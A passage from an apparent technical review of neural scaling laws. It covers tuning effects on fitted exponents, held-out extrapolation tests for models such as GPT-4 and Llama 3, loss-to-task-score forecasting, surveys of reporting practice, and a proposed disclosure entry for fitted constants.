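- With 256, it predicted the larger models accurately.

Small models need so much tuning because few settings suit them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character (roughly 0.3 nats per token) of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million parameters. Someone who tries four combinations therefore has a 28% chance of getting that close with the smaller model and a 73% chance with the larger one. If all sizes get the same insufficient amount of tuning, the small models look worse than they are, which exaggerates the benefit of scale.

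An experienced team would probably need fewer than 256 runs, since the search included learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.1 and many of those are obviously bad. If data grow in proportion to parameters, even 256 runs at 4 million parameters use less than half a percent of the compute of one run at a billion.

Lourie and colleagues also report that the way of counting parameters makes little difference, which seems to contradict the two 2024 studies. But they judged each count by how well the resulting law fits and predicts the loss, whereas the earlier studies examined the allocation exponent. The runs of Pearce and Song show that two counts can each give a reasonable power law for the same losses and still lead to very different recommended model sizes. Decay, by contrast, cut prediction error by 98% in the experiments of Lourie and colleagues but barely changed the allocation exponent in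 those of Porian and colleagues.

The results support extrapolation only over a short distance. The test model was eight times the size of the largest one in the fit. Scaling laws fitted to independent samples of 128 runs per size agreed near the data, but their floors varied widely.

The choice of floor can reverse a conclusion about which of two model designs is better at large scale. Transformers contain normalization layers, which keep internal values in a stable range, and designers can place them before or after the main computation of each block. The "before" design did better at every size tested. Lourie and colleagues' fits predicted that the "after" design would overtake it at larger scales if each design had its own floor, but not if they shared one. The two fits predicted the held-out models about equally well, so the data could not show which assumption was right.

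### Does the optimizer change the exponent?

A better training method could reduce the parameters or data needed to reach a given loss by the same proportion at every scale, or it could make the loss fall faster with scale. The difference matters for forecasts because the method's advantage keeps growing only in the second case.

Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, found the second kind of effect in random-feature regression, a simplified setting. The size exponent was about 0.12 with ordinary gradient descent and about 0.31 with the full natural gradient, a more sophisticated method. At those values, doubling the model's size would cut the loss by 8% with gradient descent and 19% with the natural gradient. They leave open whether this holds for large language models, and cite recent evidence that the advantage may shrink with scale.

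*Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling* (2026) provides contrary evidence from a comparison of seven optimizers. The course of training and the best learning rate differed between optimizers, but once the learning rate was right for each budget, the loss fell with data at an exponent of about 1/3 for all seven. On this account, an optimizer changes the exponent mainly when its settings are wrong for part of the range, much as in the 2020 study.

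Some differences in exponent between recipes remain after tuning. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) fitted a separate compute-optimal recipe for each architecture to rule out poor settings as the cause. Enlarging a model during training, instead of training each size from scratch, still improved the exponent, as did a change in architecture.

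Separate fits may not be able to show whether exponents differ between optimizers for real models. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) found that fitting all five constants separately for each optimizer gave unreliable values. It instead shares the five constants across optimizers and gives each optimizer two efficiency factors, one for model size and one for data. This makes the fit much more stable, but it assumes that the exponents are the same for every optimizer. Anyone who uses such a fit in a long-range forecast should state that assumption.

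### Uncertainty from the training recipe

Porian and colleagues' 95% intervals for the exponent on RefinedWeb were at most 0.03 wide, but their changes to the set-up moved the exponent by 0.34. The intervals were calculated correctly, but resampling only shows how much an estimate would vary if someone repeated the experiment with the same settings. It cannot detect a problem with those settings, such as a warmup that is too long for the small models. When they counted the last layer but corrected nothing else, the interval for the best model size at Chinchilla's budget was 630 to 916 billion parameters, whereas the estimate from the tuned runs was 77 billion.

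An allocation exponent therefore depends on the whole procedure that produced the runs, including the settings at each size and the way of counting. The value of about 0.5 has better support than 0.73 because it comes from runs closer to the lowest possible loss at each size, which the equation is meant to describe. Experiments with different data and code have also found it. This justifies using it for well-tuned transformers on ordinary text, but not as a general law of how AI scales.

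Fitted exponents still vary somewhat among careful studies. Porian and colleagues got an exponent of 0.518 on OpenWebText2, and they note that DeepSeek got 0.578 on the same dataset. DeepSeek attributed its higher value to the quality of the text, while Porian and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek trained on the same text more than once. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated their equal-compute analysis on another web collection and on code, and again found roughly equal growth in model size and data.

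Videau and colleagues fitted their extended equation, with the extra power, to two large sets of runs in the same way. The constants imply an allocation exponent of about 0.55 for the first set and 0.46 for the second, so the best number of tokens per parameter falls as compute grows in the first set but rises in the second. Videau and colleagues conclude that the direction depends on the data and architecture. Over a thousandfold increase in compute, the two exponents would give model sizes that differ by a factor of nearly two.

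Forecasters also have to assume that developers will keep choosing good settings as models grow. Developers often choose them using further fitted laws, such as those for batch size and learning rate, whose exponents are also uncertain. For the models that Porian and colleagues trained, their law and DeepSeek's gave learning rates that differed by a factor of two to three. Errors in these settings probably matter less for large models, which tolerate a wider range, but the tests of that tolerance stop at a few hundred million parameters.

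Refitting the exponent under a few defensible recipes would give a range that reflects the uncertainty better than the bootstrap alone, and it takes little compute compared with the run it informs. Porian and colleagues' tuning search took 2 × 10^20 operations, about 0.03% of the compute used to train Chinchilla. They estimate that a search limited to their smaller models would have found similar settings with less than a tenth of that compute.

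## Predictions tested on larger models

Bootstrap intervals leave out mistakes in the training recipe and in the shape of the equation. Both can come to light when somebody predicts the loss of a larger model and then trains it. This held-out test has four steps:

1. Fit the equation to the small runs only.
2. Fix all the constants.
3. Put the size and training data of a larger run into the equation and write down the predicted loss.
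4. Compare the prediction with the loss that the larger run reaches.

The held-out runs have to be larger than the fitted ones, because runs picked at random would mostly lie between fitted runs, where even a wrong equation can predict well. The constants also have to stay fixed, since adjusting them after seeing a held-out result makes that run part of the fit.

### The best fit can be a poor forecast

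Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022), in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, argued that researchers should judge a scaling law by its extrapolation error rather than its fit. In their main example, they trained an image classifier on increasing numbers of labelled pictures and measured its error rate on a standard recognition test. They fitted a floor, a coefficient and an exponent to the results for up to 500 million pictures. Curves with exponents from 0.24 to 0.40 nearly overlapped on these data. An exponent of 0.24 fitted best, but 0.40 gave better predictions for one to two billion pictures. Ten times as many pictures remove 42% of the error above the floor with an exponent of 0.24, and 60% with 0.40.

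Choosing 0.40 for this reason means that the results for one to two billion pictures helped select the exponent, so only even larger runs could test how well it predicts. Most of the paper's other tests also extrapolated by at most a doubling, because Alabdulmohsin and colleagues fitted the lower half of each data range and predicted the upper half. Even over that distance, including a floor made the predictions more accurate. For five language models with 17 million to 1.07 billion parameters, an equation without a floor missed the held-out (rescaled) losses by about 1.5% to 2.3%, and one with a floor missed them by 0.06% to 0.19%.

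A poor fit is a useful warning that a prediction may be inaccurate. In *Scaling Laws Under the Microscope*, Ivgi, Carmon and Berant (2022) used eight small models to predict how BERT-Base, a language model with 85 million parameters, would score on nine tasks. The errors were between 0.2% and 2.6% on the four tasks where the power law fitted well (R² above 0.95), and between 0.9% and 17.5% on the other five.

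### Typical errors across published models

The broadest evidence on prediction errors for held-out models comes from *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* by Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024). They collected the losses of 485 published models from more than 40 families, where a family is a set of models that differ only in size and amount of training. They fitted over 1,000 scaling laws, each time leaving out the largest model size in the family and predicting its loss.

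The best laws typically had errors of about 4%. Choshen and colleagues consider this close to the best achievable, because training the same model again from a different random start can change the loss by up to 3.5%. They regard predictions with errors of up to 20% as still useful for choosing between designs, since most published comparisons of training decisions report differences of 4% to 50%. The 20% threshold is generous, because assuming that the large model will be no better than the best small one gives an average error of 18%.

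An error of 4% may be fine for comparing designs, but it is large for a long-range forecast. At Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.97 nats, a 4% error is 0.08 nats, which is half of all the loss that further scaling could remove under the 2024 constants.

Several choices reduced the errors:

- **Use losses recorded during training.** Hoffmann and colleagues had warned that the loss partway through a learning-rate schedule is too high. In these tests the additional data usually outweighed that distortion.
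- **Drop the first 10 billion tokens.** For the Pythia models and for OPT, a family from Meta, this cut errors from more than 15% to between 4% and 10%.
- **Train about five models.** Several small models often gave better predictions than a few large ones.
- **Stay close to the target size if possible.** This helped less consistently. With enough models, predictions for a Pythia model 34 times larger were still reliable.

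The number of models matters because one unusual run can make a forecast less accurate. Adding the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model made some predictions worse, and cross-validation on the smaller models did not reveal the problem.

Lourie and colleagues derive the size of this effect in their study of small models. For a power law without a floor, the logarithm of the extrapolated loss is a weighted sum of the logarithms of the measured losses. If there are five runs, each with ten times the compute of the one before, and the forecast is for 100 times the compute of the largest, the largest run has a weight of 1.0 and the smallest −0.6. A loss that is 1% too high in the largest run makes the forecast 1% too high, and the same error in the smallest run makes it 0.6% too low. At 10,000 times the compute of the largest run, the weights are 1.4 and −1.0.

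Choshen and colleagues also tested reused constants by taking A and α, the coefficient and exponent of the size term, from an earlier study and estimating only the remaining constants for each new model family. For OLMo, an open model family, this predicted the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model from 1-billion-parameter runs to within 1%. For OPT's largest model, with 175 billion parameters, the errors were 37%, 25% and 15% when they extrapolated from models with 8.7, 13 and 30 billion parameters. Reused constants can work very well, but without a held-out test a team cannot tell whether they suit its own models.

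Across model families, the five fitted constants vary together so closely that three combinations of them account for 99.49% of the variation. Choshen and colleagues suggest that the equation may need fewer constants. The fitting procedure could also produce this pattern, because a larger A can offset a larger α within the range of the data.

### The forecasts for GPT-4 and Llama 3

Two companies have reported held-out predictions over much longer distances. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company describes how it forecast GPT-4's final loss on its own internal code, which was not in the training data. It fitted

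L(C) = aC^b + c

to models trained in the same way with up to 10,000 times less compute. Here c is the floor and b is a negative exponent. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the run started, without using any partial results, and reports that it was highly accurate.

OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a test of Python programming, using models trained with up to 1,000 times less compute. It assumed that the average of −log(pass rate) falls with compute C as α·C^(−k). It left out the 15 hardest problems because small models almost never solve them, and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It registered its predictions before training ended. The published chart shows the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very close. Predictions for four other groups were almost as accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest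 group.

These results are good evidence that a company with consistent training methods can extrapolate a long way, but they are of little use for checking anyone else's constants. Citing competition and safety, OpenAI did not disclose the values of a, b and c, GPT-4's size or its training compute, and its charts show compute only relative to GPT-4's. Outsiders therefore can't refit the curve or check whether other fits that were nearly as good would have given different forecasts.

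Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a forecast of a benchmark score, made in two steps. The benchmark was ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions:

1. Fit a straight line that relates training compute to the negative log-likelihood of the correct answers, using models trained with 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 operations.
2. Fit an S-shaped curve (a sigmoid) that relates this likelihood to accuracy, using the same models and the older Llama 2 models.

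Training the largest Llama 3 model took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, 3,800 times as many as the largest run used for the first step of the forecast. Meta says the forecast "only slightly underestimates" the model's performance, but does not report the constants of either curve, the predicted score or an error margin.

This test was easier than the extrapolation distance suggests. After fine-tuning, the model scored 96.9%, and a curve that levels off near 100% can't be far wrong there. The Llama 2 models also shortened the extrapolation in the second step, from likelihood to accuracy, because the largest of them used about a fiftieth of Llama 3's compute. Using them assumes that likelihood translates into accuracy the same way despite their different training data and tokenizer.

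Meta printed the constants of its allocation rule, which comes from the biased parabola method. The rule gives the best number of training tokens as 0.29·C^0.53, where C is the training compute in operations. At 3.8 × 10^25 operations this is 10.5 trillion tokens, but the paper's forecast is 16.55 trillion. Rounding doesn't explain the whole gap, since even the upper rounding limits of the two constants, 0.295 and 0.535, give only 14.3 trillion.

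### Predictions on record before the result

Marin, the open project behind the Delphi models, has registered its forecasts in public, whereas a company that publishes a forecast after the run can choose which successes to report. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the project used runs with 300 times less compute to predict the loss of a 25-billion-parameter model trained with 10^23 operations, and the prediction was within 0.2%. For a loss of 2 nats, that would be an error of at most 0.004 nats.

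The small runs alone did not guarantee such a result, because the near-optimal fits that Mlodozeniec and Frei found for the Delphi runs differed by a factor of 14 or more in compute at the same distance. Marin's success supports its choice of equation and its control over the training recipe, but another team with equally good small runs could choose a worse fit.

Marin repeated the exercise with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token (16 billion out of 129 billion). Percy Liang reports in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (2026) that the team registered a predicted loss of 2.252 about a month before the run finished, and that the final loss was lower. Although a lower loss is better for the model, the difference still counts as forecast error.

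Other teams have fitted a law first and trained the test models afterwards. *Predict before you train* (2026) did this for models that analyse particle collisions. It fitted the law to 136 combinations of model size and compute budget, none above 3 × 10^18 operations, using the best run for each combination from several learning rates and random seeds. Its predictions for five later models were off by 0.26% on average and 0.66% at most.

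A forecast can also be open to testing before anybody has trained the model. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) gives the full fitted equation for models that generate driving videos:

L = 0.0596 + 0.1042·N^(−0.2126), with N in millions of parameters.

The largest model in that study had 1.1 billion parameters. For a 9-billion-parameter model trained on the same amount of data, the equation predicts a loss of about 0.0746, which anyone can check by training one.

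Claims of successful extrapolation should include the prediction error. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fitted an equation to models with 14 and 30 million parameters and used it to predict the loss of models with 60 to 600 million. It describes the law as transferring "cleanly", but the typical held-out error was 0.079 in the logarithm of the loss, or about 8%, compared with 0.048 in the fitted runs. The test was demanding, with up to 64 passes over the same data, but the error was still twice what Choshen and colleagues found for the best laws.

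### From loss to task scores

People mostly care about what a model can do, so forecasters often convert the predicted loss into a test score. A common choice for this second curve is the logistic function,

score = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀))),

where b is the score from guessing, a is the largest possible gain over guessing, k is the steepness and L₀ is the loss at the midpoint. These four constants come on top of the five in the standard equation.

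The second curve can also magnify errors from the first. Suppose guessing gives 25%, the maximum is 100% and k is 10 per nat. At the midpoint, the score changes by 1.9 percentage points for every 0.01 nats, so a loss forecast that is off by 0.04 nats (about 2% of a typical loss) shifts the predicted score by 7.5 points. At a score of 97%, the same error shifts the prediction by only about 1 point.

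Some of the additional error comes from the test itself. In a multiple-choice test, the model's answer is the option it gives the highest probability. If it gives the correct option 30%, it is right when the others have 25%, 25% and 20%, but wrong when one of them has 40%. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) identifies this dependence on the wrong options as the reason such scores are hard to predict. The average loss on ordinary text contains little information about the probabilities of the wrong options.

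Small models may also provide no usable data for the second curve. Marin reports that its models' scores on the harder measures stay near chance below about 10^21 operations, even as the underlying probabilities improve smoothly. Those scores alone could not determine the midpoint or steepness of a logistic curve.

The fitted constants also depend on how the test is run. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) applied an equation like OpenAI's, with a floor added, to GSM8K, a set of school math problems. It counted a problem as solved if any of several attempts succeeded. As the number of attempts increased, the fitted exponent rose from 0.121 to 0.375 and the coefficient grew by about four orders of magnitude. Ten times the compute removes 24% of the error above the floor with the first exponent and 58% with the second. The number of attempts is an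 assumed constant, and a forecast of pass rates is hard to interpret without it.

One alternative is to fit accuracy directly to the training budget, without using the loss. Krajewski and colleagues (2026) did this in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, using models with up to 17 billion parameters. This avoids the second set of constants, but they tested it only on budgets up to 6.7 times larger than those in the fit. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) instead replaced the average loss with a proxy, a measure closer to the task, and extrapolated the ARC Challenge accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model over the course of its training. The typical error was 0.02 with the proxy, compared with 0.07 with a sigmoid function of the loss and 0.13 with an exponential function of the loss.

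### How many tasks scale predictably?

Both approaches assume that the task score follows a regular curve. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined published results for 46 tasks and found that only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On each of the other 28, the score got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to interpret or showed no trend.

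Measuring the loss on a different text can reverse a comparison between models. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on two web collections, C4 and RedPajama, by their scores on questions about conversations. The RedPajama models seemed to reach good scores sooner when the loss was measured on web text, but the C4 models seemed to do so when it was measured on computer code.

Results for the same task also differed between studies. On a test of common-sense questions, scores rose and fell with scale in one study but followed a clean curve in a second, which used more answer options. On a test of yes-or-no questions, the second study showed no trend, but only because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. The trend was visible in the first study, which covered a wider range.

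The 39% figure is for one collection of tasks and one definition of "predictable", which requires a nearly straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. A task with a sudden jump doesn't meet that definition, even if a sigmoid would describe it well. For the 18 tasks that did meet it, the line fitted the available models, but some might fail the harder test of predicting a larger model.

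### Do more flexible equations predict better?

If no simple curve suits every task, researchers can fit a more flexible one, such as a broken power law, whose slope can change at one or more points. Each break adds constants for its position, its sharpness and the change in slope. Alternatively, they can train a neural network to predict the scores instead of using a fixed equation.

In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) compared a neural network with the logistic and broken scaling laws. They trained the network on 144 public training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters. For each new run, the network used the task scores from the first 20% of training and the model's probabilities for individual tokens to predict the scores for the remaining 80%. The logistic and broken laws used the true loss at each point they predicted, so their results included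 no error from predicting the loss.

The errors in the table below are in percentage points of accuracy, averaged over 66 tasks. The published averages are 3.56 for the logistic curve and 1.99 for the full network. The other figures were calculated from the published errors for each task, with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, counted as 57 tasks (one per subject).

| Method | Information about the new run | Average error |
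| --- | --- | --- |
| Average score in the training data | none | 4.1 |
| Broken power law | true loss at the target point | 3.9 |
| Logistic curve | true loss at the target point | 3.6 |
| Network without token probabilities | early task scores | 2.1 |
| Full network | early task scores and token probabilities | 2.0 |

The broken law's additional constants did not help overall. The law beat the logistic curve on 4 of the paper's 10 benchmarks and did worse on 6. Neither was much better than guessing the average score for the task. Both had about four times as much error on model families outside the training data as on new runs of models in it.

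The network was clearly more accurate than the two equations, but most of its advantage came from early task scores that the equations did not receive. Because it needs those scores, a developer can use it to decide whether to continue a run but, in this form, cannot use it to forecast results before training of the large model starts. The network's uncertainty estimates were good, since the interval meant to contain 80% of the scores contained 77.6%.

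Extra constants have improved held-out predictions more clearly when they stand for something the researchers varied in the small runs. The standard equation has no term for repeated data. In *InfoLaw*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fitted a conventional power law to models with 252 million to 1.2 billion parameters, some of which had seen their best training text many times. It described those models well but underestimated the loss of larger ones. A law with terms for data quality and repetition, fitted to 27 runs, predicted the loss of models with up to 7 billion parameters with an average error of 0.15% and a maximum of 0.96%.

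Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining*, did something similar for training with low-precision numbers, which saves compute but adds rounding errors. Earlier laws treated rounding as a loss of effective parameters or data, so a larger model or more text could always make up for it. Kim and colleagues showed mathematically that part of the error can persist however long training continues, and they represented it with two new constants that act like an addition to the floor. On held-out runs, their law's squared error was up to 11 times lower than that of earlier laws, equivalent to a typical error about 3.3 times lower. Their own models had at most 0.9 billion parameters.

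*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) replaced the standard equation with a simplified model of the training process that includes the batch size. This model predicted losses better than the standard equation did at up to 1,000 times the compute of the runs used for fitting.

Adding flexibility without such a reason has worked less well. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues added a constant to the ordinary power law with a floor to describe the early stage of training, when a model does little better than guessing. This gave the best extrapolation in over 70% of their image tasks, where many curves include that stage. It made little difference for language models, whose curves mostly leave that stage out. Lourie and colleagues tried several flexible models that predict the loss for any combination of training settings. None predicted the loss of larger models as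 accurately as the plain scaling law, although its task was easier because it predicted only the loss at the best settings.

Even a flexible equation can't predict a break in the scaling trend beyond the largest run used to fit it, because the constants for the break's position and size would have to be assumed rather than fitted.

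## Surveys of reporting practice and proposals for disclosure

Besiroglu and colleagues had to read data from the Chinchilla runs off a chart because the original team had not released it. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers on scaling and found that most left out details needed to reproduce the results.

### What 51 papers left out

For each paper, Li and colleagues recorded the equation, the training set-up, the evaluation and the fitting method, and whether the researchers had released their code, trained models or scores. Most of the papers are about language models. The rest cover images, speech, translation, games and recommendation systems.

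| Detail | Papers with it | Papers without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quantified scaling law | 45 | 6 |
| Description of training set-up | 40 | 11 |
| Definition of the equation's variables | 36 | 15 |
| Description of evaluation | 29 | 22 |
| Description of curve fitting | 28 | 23 |
| Analysis code | 19 | 32 |
| Scores or trained models | 17 | 34 |

At least 17 of the papers give a law without explaining how the researchers fitted it. Six have no quantified law, so they had no fitting method to report. Another concern is that 15 papers don't explain how the researchers counted parameters or compute. Differences in how they counted were the largest single cause of the disagreement between Kaplan and colleagues and Hoffmann and colleagues.

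Only 25 of the 51 papers report any check of the law, usually a comparison with larger models. Where the number of data points is known, it ranges from four to several hundred and is mostly below 50. The most influential studies are no more open than the rest. According to Li and colleagues, neither those two teams nor Meta, for its Llama 3 scaling laws, released training code, analysis code, trained models or scores.

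An experiment outside deep learning gives some idea of how much a fitted exponent can depend on details missing from a written method. In *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data* (Ding, 2026), 127 graduate students followed the same written protocol, each on three of 18 small data sets. The protocol fixed the models, the training fractions and the random seed, but not choices such as how to fill in missing values. For the same model and data set, the fitted exponent varied between students with an average standard deviation of 14% of its mean. If the mean is 0.5, the range within one standard deviation is 0.43 to 0.57, and ten times the data would remove between 63% and 73% of the error above the floor. The study used decision trees, linear models and similar methods, with only seven points per curve, so the spread for language models could be quite different.

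### Refits that changed one choice at a time

Li and colleagues also tested which details matter. They fitted scaling laws to three sets of runs, then varied one choice at a time. The sets were 245 recovered Chinchilla runs, the runs of Porian and colleagues, and runs of their own models, which had 12 million to 1 billion parameters. Every choice they examined had some effect on the fitted law.

The range of token-to-parameter ratios had a particularly clear effect on the predicted optimum. A law fitted only to runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter put the best ratio below 18 at budgets above 10^22 operations, while one fitted only to runs with at least 22 put it above 22. A team that trains only near the ratio it expects to be best may therefore get that ratio back from the fit. Removing the largest models also shifted the predicted optimum considerably.

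In the runs of Porian and colleagues, leaving the embedding parameters out of the model size changed the scaling law substantially, and more so at larger scale. Leaving them out of the compute count made very little difference, and replacing the full count with 6ND made no visible difference.

The starting point of the search also affected the results. On the Chinchilla runs, a search that started from the constants Hoffmann and colleagues had published returned almost the same constants, although a search from the full grid found a better fit. The optimizer probably stopped too early, as it had in the original study. Changing the penalty had a smaller effect than most other choices, but the recommended sizes still varied widely. Many of the optimizers gave similar results, and the exceptions followed no clear pattern.

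Li and colleagues could not get a usable result from Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 equation because their fits kept implying that the best amount of training data was a single data point. They attribute this partly to how little Kaplan and colleagues reported about their own fitting.

These refits show how sensitive the constants are, but not which choices are right. Li and colleagues often judged a fit by how close it was to the published laws, which may be wrong. They recommend a fixed learning rate, or one that follows a set formula, because choosing the best rate for each run gave less stable fits. But stability is weak evidence of accuracy, since a near-perfect power law can have a badly wrong exponent, as Porian and colleagues had shown. Li and colleagues accept that no set of rules guarantees a good fit, and propose fuller reporting instead.

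### What each checklist item would expose

Their checklist has 24 questions about the equation, the training, the data collection and the fitting. The table groups these questions and gives, for each group, a failure that honest answers could expose.

| Questions in the checklist | Failure an answer could expose |
| --- | --- |
| Which equation, variables and constants? What does the equation assume? | A missing floor, or the assumption that size and data act separately |
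| On what principles is the equation derived? | A form borrowed from another setting without a reason |
| How many models, at which sizes, on how much data? Is any data repeated? | Runs at a single token-to-parameter ratio, too narrow a range of scale, or repeated text treated as new |
| How are parameters, data and compute counted? | An uncounted embedding or last layer |
| How are the training settings chosen, and do they change with scale? | Settings that handicap small models, such as a long warmup |
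| Which points in training supply the losses? | Losses from before the learning rate has decayed |
| What is the metric, on what data, and is it modified? | Constants that hold for only one test text, or interpolated losses treated as measurements |
| What are the penalty, algorithm, settings and starting points? | A search that stopped early or missed better fits |
| Are any data points left out? | A constant that depends on a few runs, as β does on five Chinchilla runs |
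| How is the law's correctness checked? | No test on a larger model |
| Are the code and trained models open? | A difference between the written method and the actual one |

The last question matters most for catching mistakes. In the survey, the Chinchilla paper does well on the written description of its fit, which includes the penalty, algorithm, settings and starting grid. But the printed formula did not match the code, so even complete written answers would have repeated the error. Outsiders needed either the code or the runs to find it.

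Li and colleagues filled in the checklist for their own experiments as an example. Under correctness, they wrote that their only check was to compare their results with the literature. This disclosure is useful because readers then know not to substitute any of the refitted laws for the published ones.

The questions cover how a team made a fit but little of what others need to use it. None concerns the fitted values, how far the law is extrapolated, or the number of digits printed, although rounding alone caused most of the visible misfit of the published Chinchilla constants. Confidence intervals appear only as one possible way to check the law.

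### What two recent intervals cover

Even when a paper gives intervals, their meaning depends on what the researchers varied and what they held fixed. Two papers from October 2026 explain this unusually well.

McCourt, Fiete and Chuang (2026), in *Fault-tolerant foundation models*, trained language models on simulated hardware that randomly drops parts of its calculations. They fitted a separate law for each of 17 fault rates, with an extra constant that lets the size term curve. For each fault rate they resampled the runs 1,500 times, refitted the law each time, and plotted each pair of fitted constants against each other. The curvature constant, on which their main conclusion depends, was essentially uncorrelated with the others, so a reader can infer that the curvature is not just compensating for an error in another fitted constant.

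The plots can't show whether it compensates for an error in the floor, because McCourt and colleagues fixed the floor at 1.55 instead of fitting it. Their models' losses were too far above the floor to determine its value. Fixing the floor also hides its trade-off with the exponent, which is often the strongest trade-off in a scaling law. They do report that with a floor of 1.85, the main size exponent for fault-free models would be about 0.3 and the other constants would not change meaningfully.

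They call their intervals conservative because some resamples omit the largest models, which exaggerates the uncertainty in the exponents. But holding the floor fixed understates the uncertainty in the main size exponent, so a reader can't tell whether its interval is too wide or too narrow overall.

Barseghyan, Vanyan and colleagues (2026), in *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation*, gave intervals for their prediction errors but not for their fitted constants. They fitted laws to image models trained on up to 50 million image presentations and tested them on runs of up to 400 million. They computed the intervals by resampling the test results 10,000 times without refitting the laws, and state that the intervals "do not include uncertainty from training seeds or fitting the laws". They trained each model with only one seed.

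On one collection of satellite images, their new law had an average error of 0.93 percentage points (interval 0.56 to 1.37), compared with 1.16 points (interval 0.92 to 1.42) for a law based only on compute. These intervals show how much each average depends on which of the 24 larger runs the test included, but not whether the new law would still have the lower error if somebody retrained the small models and refitted both laws.

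| Source of uncertainty | McCourt and colleagues | Barseghyan and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which runs are in the fit | Included | Left out |
| Random seed | Partly included, two seeds per setting | Left out, one seed |
| Floor (or highest possible accuracy) | Fixed, with the effect of another value | Fitted once, then held fixed |
| Which larger runs are in the test | No separate test runs | Included |
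| Training recipe | Left out | Left out |

Barseghyan and colleagues also warn against interpreting constants that ended up at the edge of the search range. One of their fits to models trained on ImageNet, a standard image collection, has a maximum accuracy of 1.05, or 105%, which is impossible and is also the largest value the search allowed. A reader who wasn't told the search limits might take 1.05 for an estimate from the data.

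The best evidence for an interval is how well it predicts new results. Hu and colleagues tested their neural network's intervals this way and found them reliable. Most scaling studies have too few large runs for such a test, so readers have to rely on the study's description of its intervals.

### What other sciences add

Physicists often report a measured quantity with two errors, a statistical error from limited data and a systematic error from the method. A bootstrap over training runs estimates only the statistical error. In Porian and colleagues' experiments, that error was far smaller than the effect of correcting the set-up. Reporting the two errors separately would keep readers from mistaking the statistical error for the whole uncertainty.

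A survey of seven fields, from climate science to political science, suggests that scaling-law papers could also disclose uncertainty in their explanatory data, which are model size, training data and compute. Researchers usually treat these as exact, although even the model sizes in the Chinchilla paper are in some doubt. The survey, *Insights into the quantification and reporting of model-related uncertainty across different disciplines* by Simmonds, Adjei and colleagues, examined 480 papers for four sources of uncertainty: the outcome data, the explanatory data, the fitted constants and the structure of the model. No field dealt fully with all four. Uncertainty in the explanatory data was covered worst, and even in the best fields just under a quarter of papers reported it.

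Simmonds and colleagues recommend that researchers name every source of uncertainty they did not quantify, explain why, and describe how it could change the result. They cite a widely publicised report of insect declines in Germany as a warning. When other researchers allowed for uncertainty in the model's structure, only one of the five declines remained clear.

The 32-item checklist in *REFORMS checklist template*, by Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, is for any science that uses machine learning. They also ask researchers to report the contexts in which they do not expect their findings to hold. For a fitted constant, these might include repeated text, a different architecture or much larger budgets.

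### A disclosure entry for one constant

These proposals can be combined into a short entry for each important constant. As an invented example, suppose a team trains 12 models with between 10^18 and 10^21 operations and fits

L = E + K·x^(−α), where x is compute in units of 10^18 operations.

The best fit has E = 1.800, K = 1.700 and α = 0.1600, and the measured losses scatter around it by about 0.01 nats. The team wants to forecast the loss at 10^23 operations and the compute needed to reach a loss of 2.0. Its entry for the floor could look like the table below. "New" marks items not in the published proposals.

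| Item | Entry for the floor, E | Origin of the item |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value and units | 1.800 nats per token, used with K = 1.700 and α = 0.1600 | New |
| Source | Fitted (the other options are derived, measured and assumed) | New as a label for each constant; Li and colleagues ask about the equation |
| Data range and limits | 12 runs, 10^18 to 10^21 operations, 20 tokens per parameter, all parameters counted, no runs excluded; not for repeated text | Li and colleagues; limits from Kapoor and colleagues |
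| Distance extrapolated | 100 times the compute of the largest run | New |
| Joint uncertainty | 90% bootstrap interval of 1.70 to 1.90; correlation with α about 0.99 | Interval and method from Kapoor and colleagues; alternative fits from Mlodozeniec and Frei |
| Uncertainty left out | Training recipe, because of cost (could move E either way); seeds, with one run per budget | Simmonds and colleagues |
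| Alternatives tried | No floor: misses of up to 0.06 nats, rejected. Squared errors: E = 1.82 | Simmonds and colleagues |
| Effect on the result | Loss at 10^23 operations: 2.04 to 2.11. Compute for a loss of 2.0: 2.3 × 10^23 to 5.6 × 10^24 | Simmonds and colleagues for values chosen in advance; new for fitted constants |

The joint uncertainty needs a few more numbers, because each floor has its own best coefficient and exponent:

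| E | K | α | Loss at 10^23 operations | Compute for a loss of 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.70 | 1.790 | 0.1449 | 2.04 | 2.3 × 10^23 |
| 1.80 | 1.700 | 0.1600 | 2.07 | 6.4 × 10^23 |
| 1.90 | 1.613 | 0.1789 | 2.11 | 5.6 × 10^24 |

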